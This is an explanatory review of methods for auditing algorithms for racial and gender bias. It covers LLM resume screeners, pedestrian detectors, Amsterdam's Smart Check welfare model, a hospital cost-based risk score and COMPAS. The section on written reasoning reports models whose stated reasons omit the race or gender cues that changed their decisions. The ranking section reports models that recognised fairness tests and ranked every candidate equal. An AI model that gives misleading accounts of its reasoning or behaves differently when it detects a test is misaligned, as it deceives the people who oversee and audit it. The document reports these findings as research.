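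The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and the prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions. They also provide little evidence about real applicants whose experience or career history differs by group. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot edit its activations, so it would have to rely on the supplier to do it.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the attribute

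Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal discrimination to an employer who reads it. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in settings where the models' decisions showed a significant gap, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed. The reasoning for these resumes never mentioned either attribute and justified the decisions on neutral grounds.

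A model's reasoning is sometimes more revealing. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some models cited the patient's race, gender or age as a reason for a biased answer. The more often a model did this, the more successful the AI auditor was (correlation 0.79). The researchers had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so had not taught them to mention or hide the bias.

An employer therefore has good reason to investigate if a hiring model mentions race in its reasoning. Reasoning that doesn't mention race is very weak evidence that race played no part, so an employer that wants to know whether it did should change the signs of race in the resume and compare the decisions.

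## Tests of finished models

A team can test a finished model by giving it inputs and recording its outputs, without examining its training data or internals. The team can run the model on labelled cases and compare its error rates across groups. It can also run a matched-input test, in which it gives the model two inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. The career-gap model, for example, would pass a matched-input test that changed only applicants' names but fail a comparison of true positive rates.

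### Error rates in pedestrian detection

A self-driving car needs a pedestrian detector, which is software that draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image. To test it, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They usually count a pedestrian as found if the overlap between the two boxes is more than half of the total area the boxes cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector does not find, or 1 minus its true positive rate. Researchers cannot compare false alarms by group, because a false alarm is a box with nobody in it.

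*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the detectors of its time did clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images. Two annotators recorded each pedestrian's apparent sex and whether the person looked like a child or an adult. One American dataset already had skin tone labels.

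| Group | Labelled pedestrians | Miss rate, average of eight detectors | Miss rate, Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 26.6% |
| Male | 8,805 | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| Female | 7,265 | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% | 3.0% |

Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, found about 94% of pedestrians with an age label, but it found 95% of adults and only 73% of children. It would be true to write in a safety case that it finds at least nine pedestrians in ten, without mentioning this difference. Children were 3% of the labelled pedestrians, so they hardly affect the overall rate. A detector that found the same share of adults and no children would still find 92% of the labelled pedestrians.

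The gaps by sex and skin tone were small on average, but some were larger at night or for individual detectors. By day, the detectors missed male and female pedestrians at almost the same rate, about 17%. At night, they missed 33.2% of male and 36.6% of female pedestrians, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. Some detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often and others missed darker-skinned people more often, so the skin-tone gaps largely cancelled out in the average. The only significant skin-tone gaps were for three detectors that missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

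Children take up fewer pixels than adults, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians whom detectors missed tended to have small boxes, so size may be one reason detectors miss children more often. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) lists unrepresentative training data among the sources of bias in robots, so a shortage of photographs of children could be another. A tester could help to separate these causes by comparing how often the detector misses children and adults whose boxes have the same height. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera would probably help more than extra photographs of children. The safety case needs a separate claim about children, because a child whom the detector misses is in danger whatever the cause.

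These figures describe research models, not any particular car, and they leave out the hardest cases, because the annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden by other objects. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested some newer detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, but compared results by posture instead of by age, sex or skin tone. The detectors were worse at finding people who had their legs together, had straight elbows or were seen from the side. The weakness with side views is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

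### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a screener's false positive rate is 10% for men and 12% for women. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, a test needs about n relevant cases in each group, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800.

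Only unsuitable applicants count towards a false positive rate, so if half of all applicants are unsuitable, the test needs around 7,700 applicants of each sex. Smaller gaps need much larger samples, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the gap. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 11% takes about 14,700 relevant cases per group.

Supporting a claim that two rates are nearly equal also takes many cases. The retrained screener's gap of two points, measured on 150 suitable applicants, is far from statistically significant. But the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is about 14 points, and the claimed limit is five. Even if the true rates were equal, the employer would need about 880 suitable applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of bringing the upper end below five points.

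In very large samples, as in the Irish census study, even a trivial gap can be significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that does not depend on the number of cases:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

The effect size Cohen's h is 0.01 for rates of 10.3% and 10%. For Cascade R-CNN's miss rates for children and adults, it is 0.63, just above the value of 0.6 that Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat as a high impact. In an assurance case, a tolerance in percentage points is probably more useful than h, since the people affected can understand it and object to it.

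### Intersections of groups

The formula gives the number of cases for each group in a comparison, so the smallest group determines how much data a team must collect. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, which would need 38,000 relevant cases in total if they were all the same size. If women from one ethnic group make up 1% of the relevant cases, a random sample has to contain 380,000 relevant cases to include 3,800 from that group. Deliberately sampling more people from small groups greatly reduces the number of cases needed.

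Dividing the pedestrian data into subgroups quickly leaves too few people for a precise estimate. One of the night-time datasets contains only 68 children. If a detector misses 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 48% to 72%. If half of those children are girls and the detector misses 60% of the girls, the interval for girls runs from about 44% to 76%.

A team may also want to know whether Black women face a disadvantage beyond what the separate gaps by race and sex would predict. To find out, it has to compare two gaps, such as the gap between Black and white women and the gap between Black and white men. This estimate includes random error from four groups instead of two, so its variance doubles for the same number of people per group. To detect a two-point difference between the gaps, the team needs about 7,700 relevant cases in each of the four groups,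 which is four times the total needed to detect a two-point gap between two groups.

More groups also mean more chances of a false alarm. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and if all ten fare equally, a test at the 5% level will still flag about two pairs on average. A standard correction, which divides the 5% by 45, raises the number of cases needed per group from 3,800 to about 8,200. A related mistake is to report the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups and judge it as if those two groups had been chosen in advance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of fairness tests for AI agents, warns that this makes noise look like bias. If eight groups of equal size fare equally, chance alone makes the gap between the highest and lowest about two and a half times the average gap between two groups.

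### Matched-input tests of language models

Economists developed the matched-input design to study human employers. They sent out invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The tester does not need to know who is suitable for the job, because resumes that differ only in name deserve the same answer. The result is therefore free of the label bias that can distort comparisons of error rates.

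Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to 14 language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name distinctively common among Black Americans and the other a name distinctively common among white Americans. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows results for six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white-coded names.

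| Model and release date | Share invited | Pairs with only the white-coded name invited | Pairs with only the Black-coded name invited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
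| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white-coded names. Its gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a well-known field experiment found among large American employers. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-coded names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

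Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models closer to neutral. The overcorrection is plausible, but only one model in the study dates from 2023, so the contrast between old and new models depends on that model. The move towards neutrality is less clear, since GLM-5.1, the newest model, has one of the larger gaps. A hiring model that favours Black applicants over otherwise identical white applicants also discriminates by race.

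### McNemar's test

GPT-3.5-turbo treated both applicants the same way in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs, so these pairs do not show which group it favours. In the remaining 1,396, called discordant pairs, the model invited only the applicant with the white-coded name in 953 and only the applicant with the Black-coded name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If the model favoured neither group, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If b and c are the two counts,

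χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 in the formula is a small correction for approximating whole numbers with a smooth curve. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so an unbiased model would be unlikely to produce this split.

Pairing also makes the test more precise. The standard error of the gap is 0.16 points with pairs, but would have been about 0.26 if the testers had used separate samples of applicants with white-coded and Black-coded names.

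McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the four pairs for the same job may have similar results. To account for this, Gao and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole advertisements, keeping each one's four pairs together. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion did not change.

### When a small gap hides many changed decisions

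GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, although it looks almost perfectly fair in the table, with a gap of −0.16 points and a χ² of about 0.5. Since it invited only 13% of applicants, roughly 45% of its invitations went to people whose otherwise identical counterparts it rejected.

One possible explanation is that the model favours white-coded names for some jobs and Black-coded names for others. If it favoured white-coded names by 5 points for half of the jobs and Black-coded names by 5 points for the other half, the average gap would be zero even though the model discriminated in every job. Alternatively, its borderline decisions may flip after any change to the text, even a change from one white-coded name to another. Such flips would be arbitrary but would not systematically harm either group. A tester can distinguish these explanations by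 splitting the results by type of job and by running pairs in which both names come from the same group. Gao and colleagues report neither comparison for race.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave medical cases to 17 language models in 24 configurations. The models rated the patient's pain and decided on treatment. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name. They also measured how often answers changed by chance, by running identical prompts with different seeds, the numbers that control the random choices a model makes as it writes.

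When the prompts stated the patient's race and sex, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs of runs that differed only in the seed. When the patient's identity changed as well, the decision changed in 19.3% of pairs. Almost all of those changes would probably have happened without the change of identity. Someone who saw only the 19.3% could easily have mistaken it for evidence of serious bias.

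None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Six comparisons were significant after a weaker correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The evidence about opioids is less precise. With the six cases in their first study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid.

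Repeating the same cases many times would not have solved this problem. If each of six cases is equally likely to favour either group, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and all six cases favour the same group in two of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%, which would not be significant after correcting for the comparisons of seven patient groups with white men. A team should base its sample size on the number of different resumes or cases, not the number of prompts it can run.

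A test can also leave a model no opportunity to discriminate. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models copied it every time. The researchers removed the rating before the main study. Otherwise they would have found no bias in those two models' pain ratings, even if the models were biased when they had no rating to copy.

### Names, wording and other signs of group membership

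A resume can reveal gender through its wording as well as the applicant's name, as Amazon's tool showed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymous resumes and made 12 versions of each, for two genders and six ethnic groups. Besides names and pronouns, they added descriptions that people often associate with men or women, such as "technical lead" or "people manager". Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

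To separate the effect of names and pronouns from that of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues mixed them on 300 resumes, for example by combining a man's name and pronouns with descriptions associated with women. They tested four of the models this way. Descriptions associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while male names and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. A test that changed only names would therefore have missed much of the gap. However, the effect of the descriptions is harder to interpret as discrimination, because an employer might have a reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

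Test results also depend on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether to hire an applicant and how much to pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same resume, but most of them offered women less money. An employer that uses a model for both decisions has to test both.

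A single name can distort a test's result. In the study of pain, when only names identified the patients, Gemma 3 rated most patients' pain slightly higher than that of the white men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, as the other patients averaged 0.13 points above "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 above "Todd Walsh". *AgentFairBench* adds that names can signal social class as well as race, so a gap between names may partly be a response to class. Using many names per group prevents one name from dominating the result, but doesn't necessarily separate the effect of race from that of class.

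*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race across 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. The cues were a name, a statement such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation and the use of African American English. The study covered three models, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. A single-cue test would have given a different result from the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

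Name tests can understate racial discrimination, partly because models often don't infer race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to state the user's race, it identified between 9% and 36% of users with Black-coded names as Black, depending on the list of names. It identified 99% when the prompt stated the user's race. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score by 10 points if it takes them to be Black, but infers this from only one Black-coded name in five. A name test would show an average gap of 2 points, while an applicant whose resume made their race obvious would lose 10.

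However, a cue can affect a model even if the model does not identify the group. OLMo 2, another of the models, never identified users of African American English as Black, but the dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. It may have been reacting to the grammar. A Black applicant who writes that way would still be affected, so a tester should include the cues that appear in real applications and report the result for each cue separately. An average over all the cues could again hide effects in opposite directions.

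Most of this research is about race and gender in the United States. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed evidence on caste in India. One study found that models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste. An employer in India could not use an American test to determine whether a model discriminates by caste.

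### Rating, ranking and the order of candidates

An employer can ask a model to rate applicants one at a time or to rank several together. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that this choice can reverse the result. Lukk gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating appeals individually, but put some minority groups at a disadvantage when ranking them side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among the applicants, the racial gap was $36 if only the names differed and $121 if the appeals also differed in other ways, which made the test less obvious.

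Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and they found no reversal. When the models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk had found. In the hiring rankings, the results ruled out a penalty as large as Lukk's biggest, 0.067 positions. The lending and triage results were not precise enough to rule out a penalty that large.

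Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size in the triage rankings to check their method. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Their method therefore provides good evidence against a large bias in triage but weak evidence against one of the size Lukk reported.

The most obvious ranking test, in which four applications differed only in the names, was useless because the models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran got informative rankings by mixing applications of different quality and making each racial group appear equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list.

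The balance of application quality across names is easy to lose. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black-coded names ended up on weaker applications, so rewording the instructions seemed to lower those applicants' scores by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

A candidate's place on the list had at least as much influence as race. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. On a common scale, this effect was nearly twice the largest effect of race or gender, although this difference could be due to chance. An employer who lists candidates alphabetically could therefore discriminate by ethnicity, because surnames that begin with early letters are more common in some ethnic groups than others. Shuffling the list for each request would prevent that.

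### Which model and prompt a result describes

A matched-input test provides evidence only about the model version and prompt that the tester used. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-coded names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-coded ones and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, so a result for one OpenAI model is weak evidence about its successor. Changing the prompt can affect the result as much as changing the model, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details.

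Settings that look purely technical can also change a model's decisions. In the study by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when it reasoned before answering. Most differences between patient groups did not change significantly, but a shift in the overall rate can affect what a test can detect. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white men, so no other group could be offered one much more often.

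Results can differ even within one study. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b invited 13% of applicants in their test of race but 45% in their test of gender, which used the same prompt and a larger set of invented applicants. They do not explain the difference. Until someone does, an employer should be cautious about relying on either result for that model.

For a screener built on a language model, the context of the fairness claim should record the model version, the complete prompt, the reasoning settings and how the employer orders and presents candidates. Companies that provide models over the internet can change them without notice, so the employer also needs a fixed version or a schedule for repeating the test. A change to any of these details is an undercutting defeater for the old result until the employer has tested the new configuration.

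## Observation of systems in use

Once a system is in use, a team can study its decisions about real people and find out whether some of those decisions were right. The records cover things a laboratory test usually leaves out, such as who applies, how staff respond to the model, and how both change over time. However, the team often learns whether a decision was right only for people the system selected, and it can rarely tell from a gap between groups what caused the gap.

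### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can pass it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

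The city gave its code and documents to journalists, who describe their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up separate contributions from each input, so staff can see what raised a score.

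The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register says that after an application was flagged, one employee checked whether it merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation worthy". More than half had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model had therefore learned from people whom caseworkers already suspected. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so any prejudice among caseworkers could have affected both who was in the data and how they were labelled.

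### The first model's errors

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. A false positive here is a person whom the model flagged without good reason. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
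|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those with nothing wrong) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant as a Dutch one. Yet the model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of their flags were mistakes. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data warranted investigation, and such measures generally conflict when the true rates differ between groups.

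The model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. But the false positive share also depends on the proportion of people in the group who have nothing wrong. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70% to match the Dutch share, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, because only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing wrong. The city would have met its target, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

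The city also measured the errors of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. These measurements gave the city a realistic baseline, and the first model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

### Reweighting the training data

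To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the opposite.

Suppose the data contains 100 Western and 100 non-Western people, of whom 40 and 60 respectively are labelled investigation worthy. If each of those 40 Western people counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 non-Western people as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50. If the remaining cases are weighted so that their totals also match, nationality no longer helps to predict the label, and inputs that act as proxies for nationality are less useful to the model.

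After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. It had also not tried to correct the gap between men and women.

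The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It considered the model a disproportionate response because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's objections. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background.

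The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city based this claim on tests from before the pilot. The claim was still in the entry after an update in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, although the entry gave the model's status as "out of use".

### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps were the reverse of the first model's.

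Accounts of the model's usefulness differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's side, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive because the evaluators could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

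In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. Welfare screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Stopping a biased model does not make the process fair if the people who take over are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this outcome hard to accept.

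### Why the bias may have reversed

The higher rate for women could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 5 points, so the model might have treated men and women equally. The same 22% relative difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men.

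The cut-off was probably too low. The model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, so it was likely to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. This would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have fixed the problem by raising the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal harder to explain.

The reweighting may have overcorrected, since it pushed the model towards flagging Western applicants more often. But the first test after reweighting showed roughly equal shares. The city also reweighted only by nationality. Overcorrection would therefore explain the reversal between men and women only if the affected inputs were related to gender too.

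The pilot's applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if the share of positive cases in each group changes, but the positive and negative cases otherwise look the same as before, some fairness measures stay constant for an unchanged model while others change. The false positive rate stays constant because it describes only people with nothing wrong. The city's measure is that rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing wrong, so it changes when that share does.

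Such a shift could have disrupted the balance the city achieved, but probably not in the direction the city observed. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares on the data in the table, its false positive rate was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. Most ordinary applicants in both groups presumably have nothing wrong, so the model would then have wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged more Dutch ones. Something else must also have changed, unless the result was due to chance.

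One possible explanation is the investigators' judgement. The pilot had the same pattern of errors as the caseworkers' process, with too many wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. If investigators cleared these groups more readily, flags for them would look wrong more often, whether a caseworker or the model had raised them. The city could have checked this by having a sample of the same files relabelled blind. Without such a check, the model's errors in the pilot can't be separated from the investigators' errors.

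### Limits of the Smart Check audit

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run on its own computers. The city returned the totals as confusion matrices for eight demographic splits, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists published this data, so anyone can recalculate the measures.

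This arrangement required trust, because the city could have altered the results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The city also could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding would explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

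An auditor cannot tell from separate totals for men, women, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants how the model treated non-Dutch women. Suppose it wrongly flagged 10% of Dutch women, 20% of non-Dutch women, 20% of Dutch men and 10% of non-Dutch men. If the four groups were the same size, the error rate would be 15% for men, women, Dutch applicants and non-Dutch applicants. The auditor would need a confusion matrix for each of the four groups to find the problem that de Zwart had warned about.

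### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one commercial score at a large teaching hospital. They had the inputs, the scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

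The score predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year without using race. Its cost predictions were nearly unbiased. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern. The test results matter because the number of diagnoses depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor.

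The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' need for care. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A simulation of the effect on access replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

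The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They compared the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest risk scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
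| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but better at finding sick ones. This experiment supports the explanation much more strongly than a gap in the hospital's records could alone.

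Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients with similar scores at random would have made the share 18.3%, and by the researchers' test this difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have made it 26.9%. An assurance case that relies on staff to catch a model's errors therefore needs evidence that they do.

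The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York regulators also acted on the study. In October 2019, they wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the product, Impact Pro (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that the company either show that Impact Pro did not discriminate by race or stop using it. An American federal rule now bans discrimination by clinical decision tools, but *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable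 care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) describes its enforcement as politically uncertain.

### COMPAS

The dispute over the COMPAS risk score also depended on which records people compared. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained scores and arrest records for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the error rates and the response.

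| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low-risk among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended among those the score predicted would do so | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica used the figures in the first two rows to argue that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same for both groups, as the third row shows. Both sides' figures were correct, and Chouldechova attributed the conflict to the difference between the groups' recorded reoffending rates.

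*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data because it did not apply the same cut-off date to them as to other defendants. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly affected the first two rows of the table, since each describes only people with the same outcome. But it inflated the third row, because a higher proportion of reoffenders makes a prediction of reoffending look more reliable.

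Both sides also treated a new arrest as a new offence. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) points out that their measures are valid only if arrests are a fair record of offending. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, some of the people counted as reoffenders would not have been counted if they had been white.

### Outcomes known only for people selected

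Welfare offices rarely find errors in applications that nobody investigates, and employers do not see how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. This limits which measures a team can calculate from ordinary records.

| Measure | Outcomes needed | If only the groups' true rates change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | None | Drifts |
| False discovery rate | People the system selected | Drifts |
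| False positive share | People the system selected | Drifts |
| False positive rate | Everyone | Stays the same |
| True positive rate | Everyone | Stays the same |

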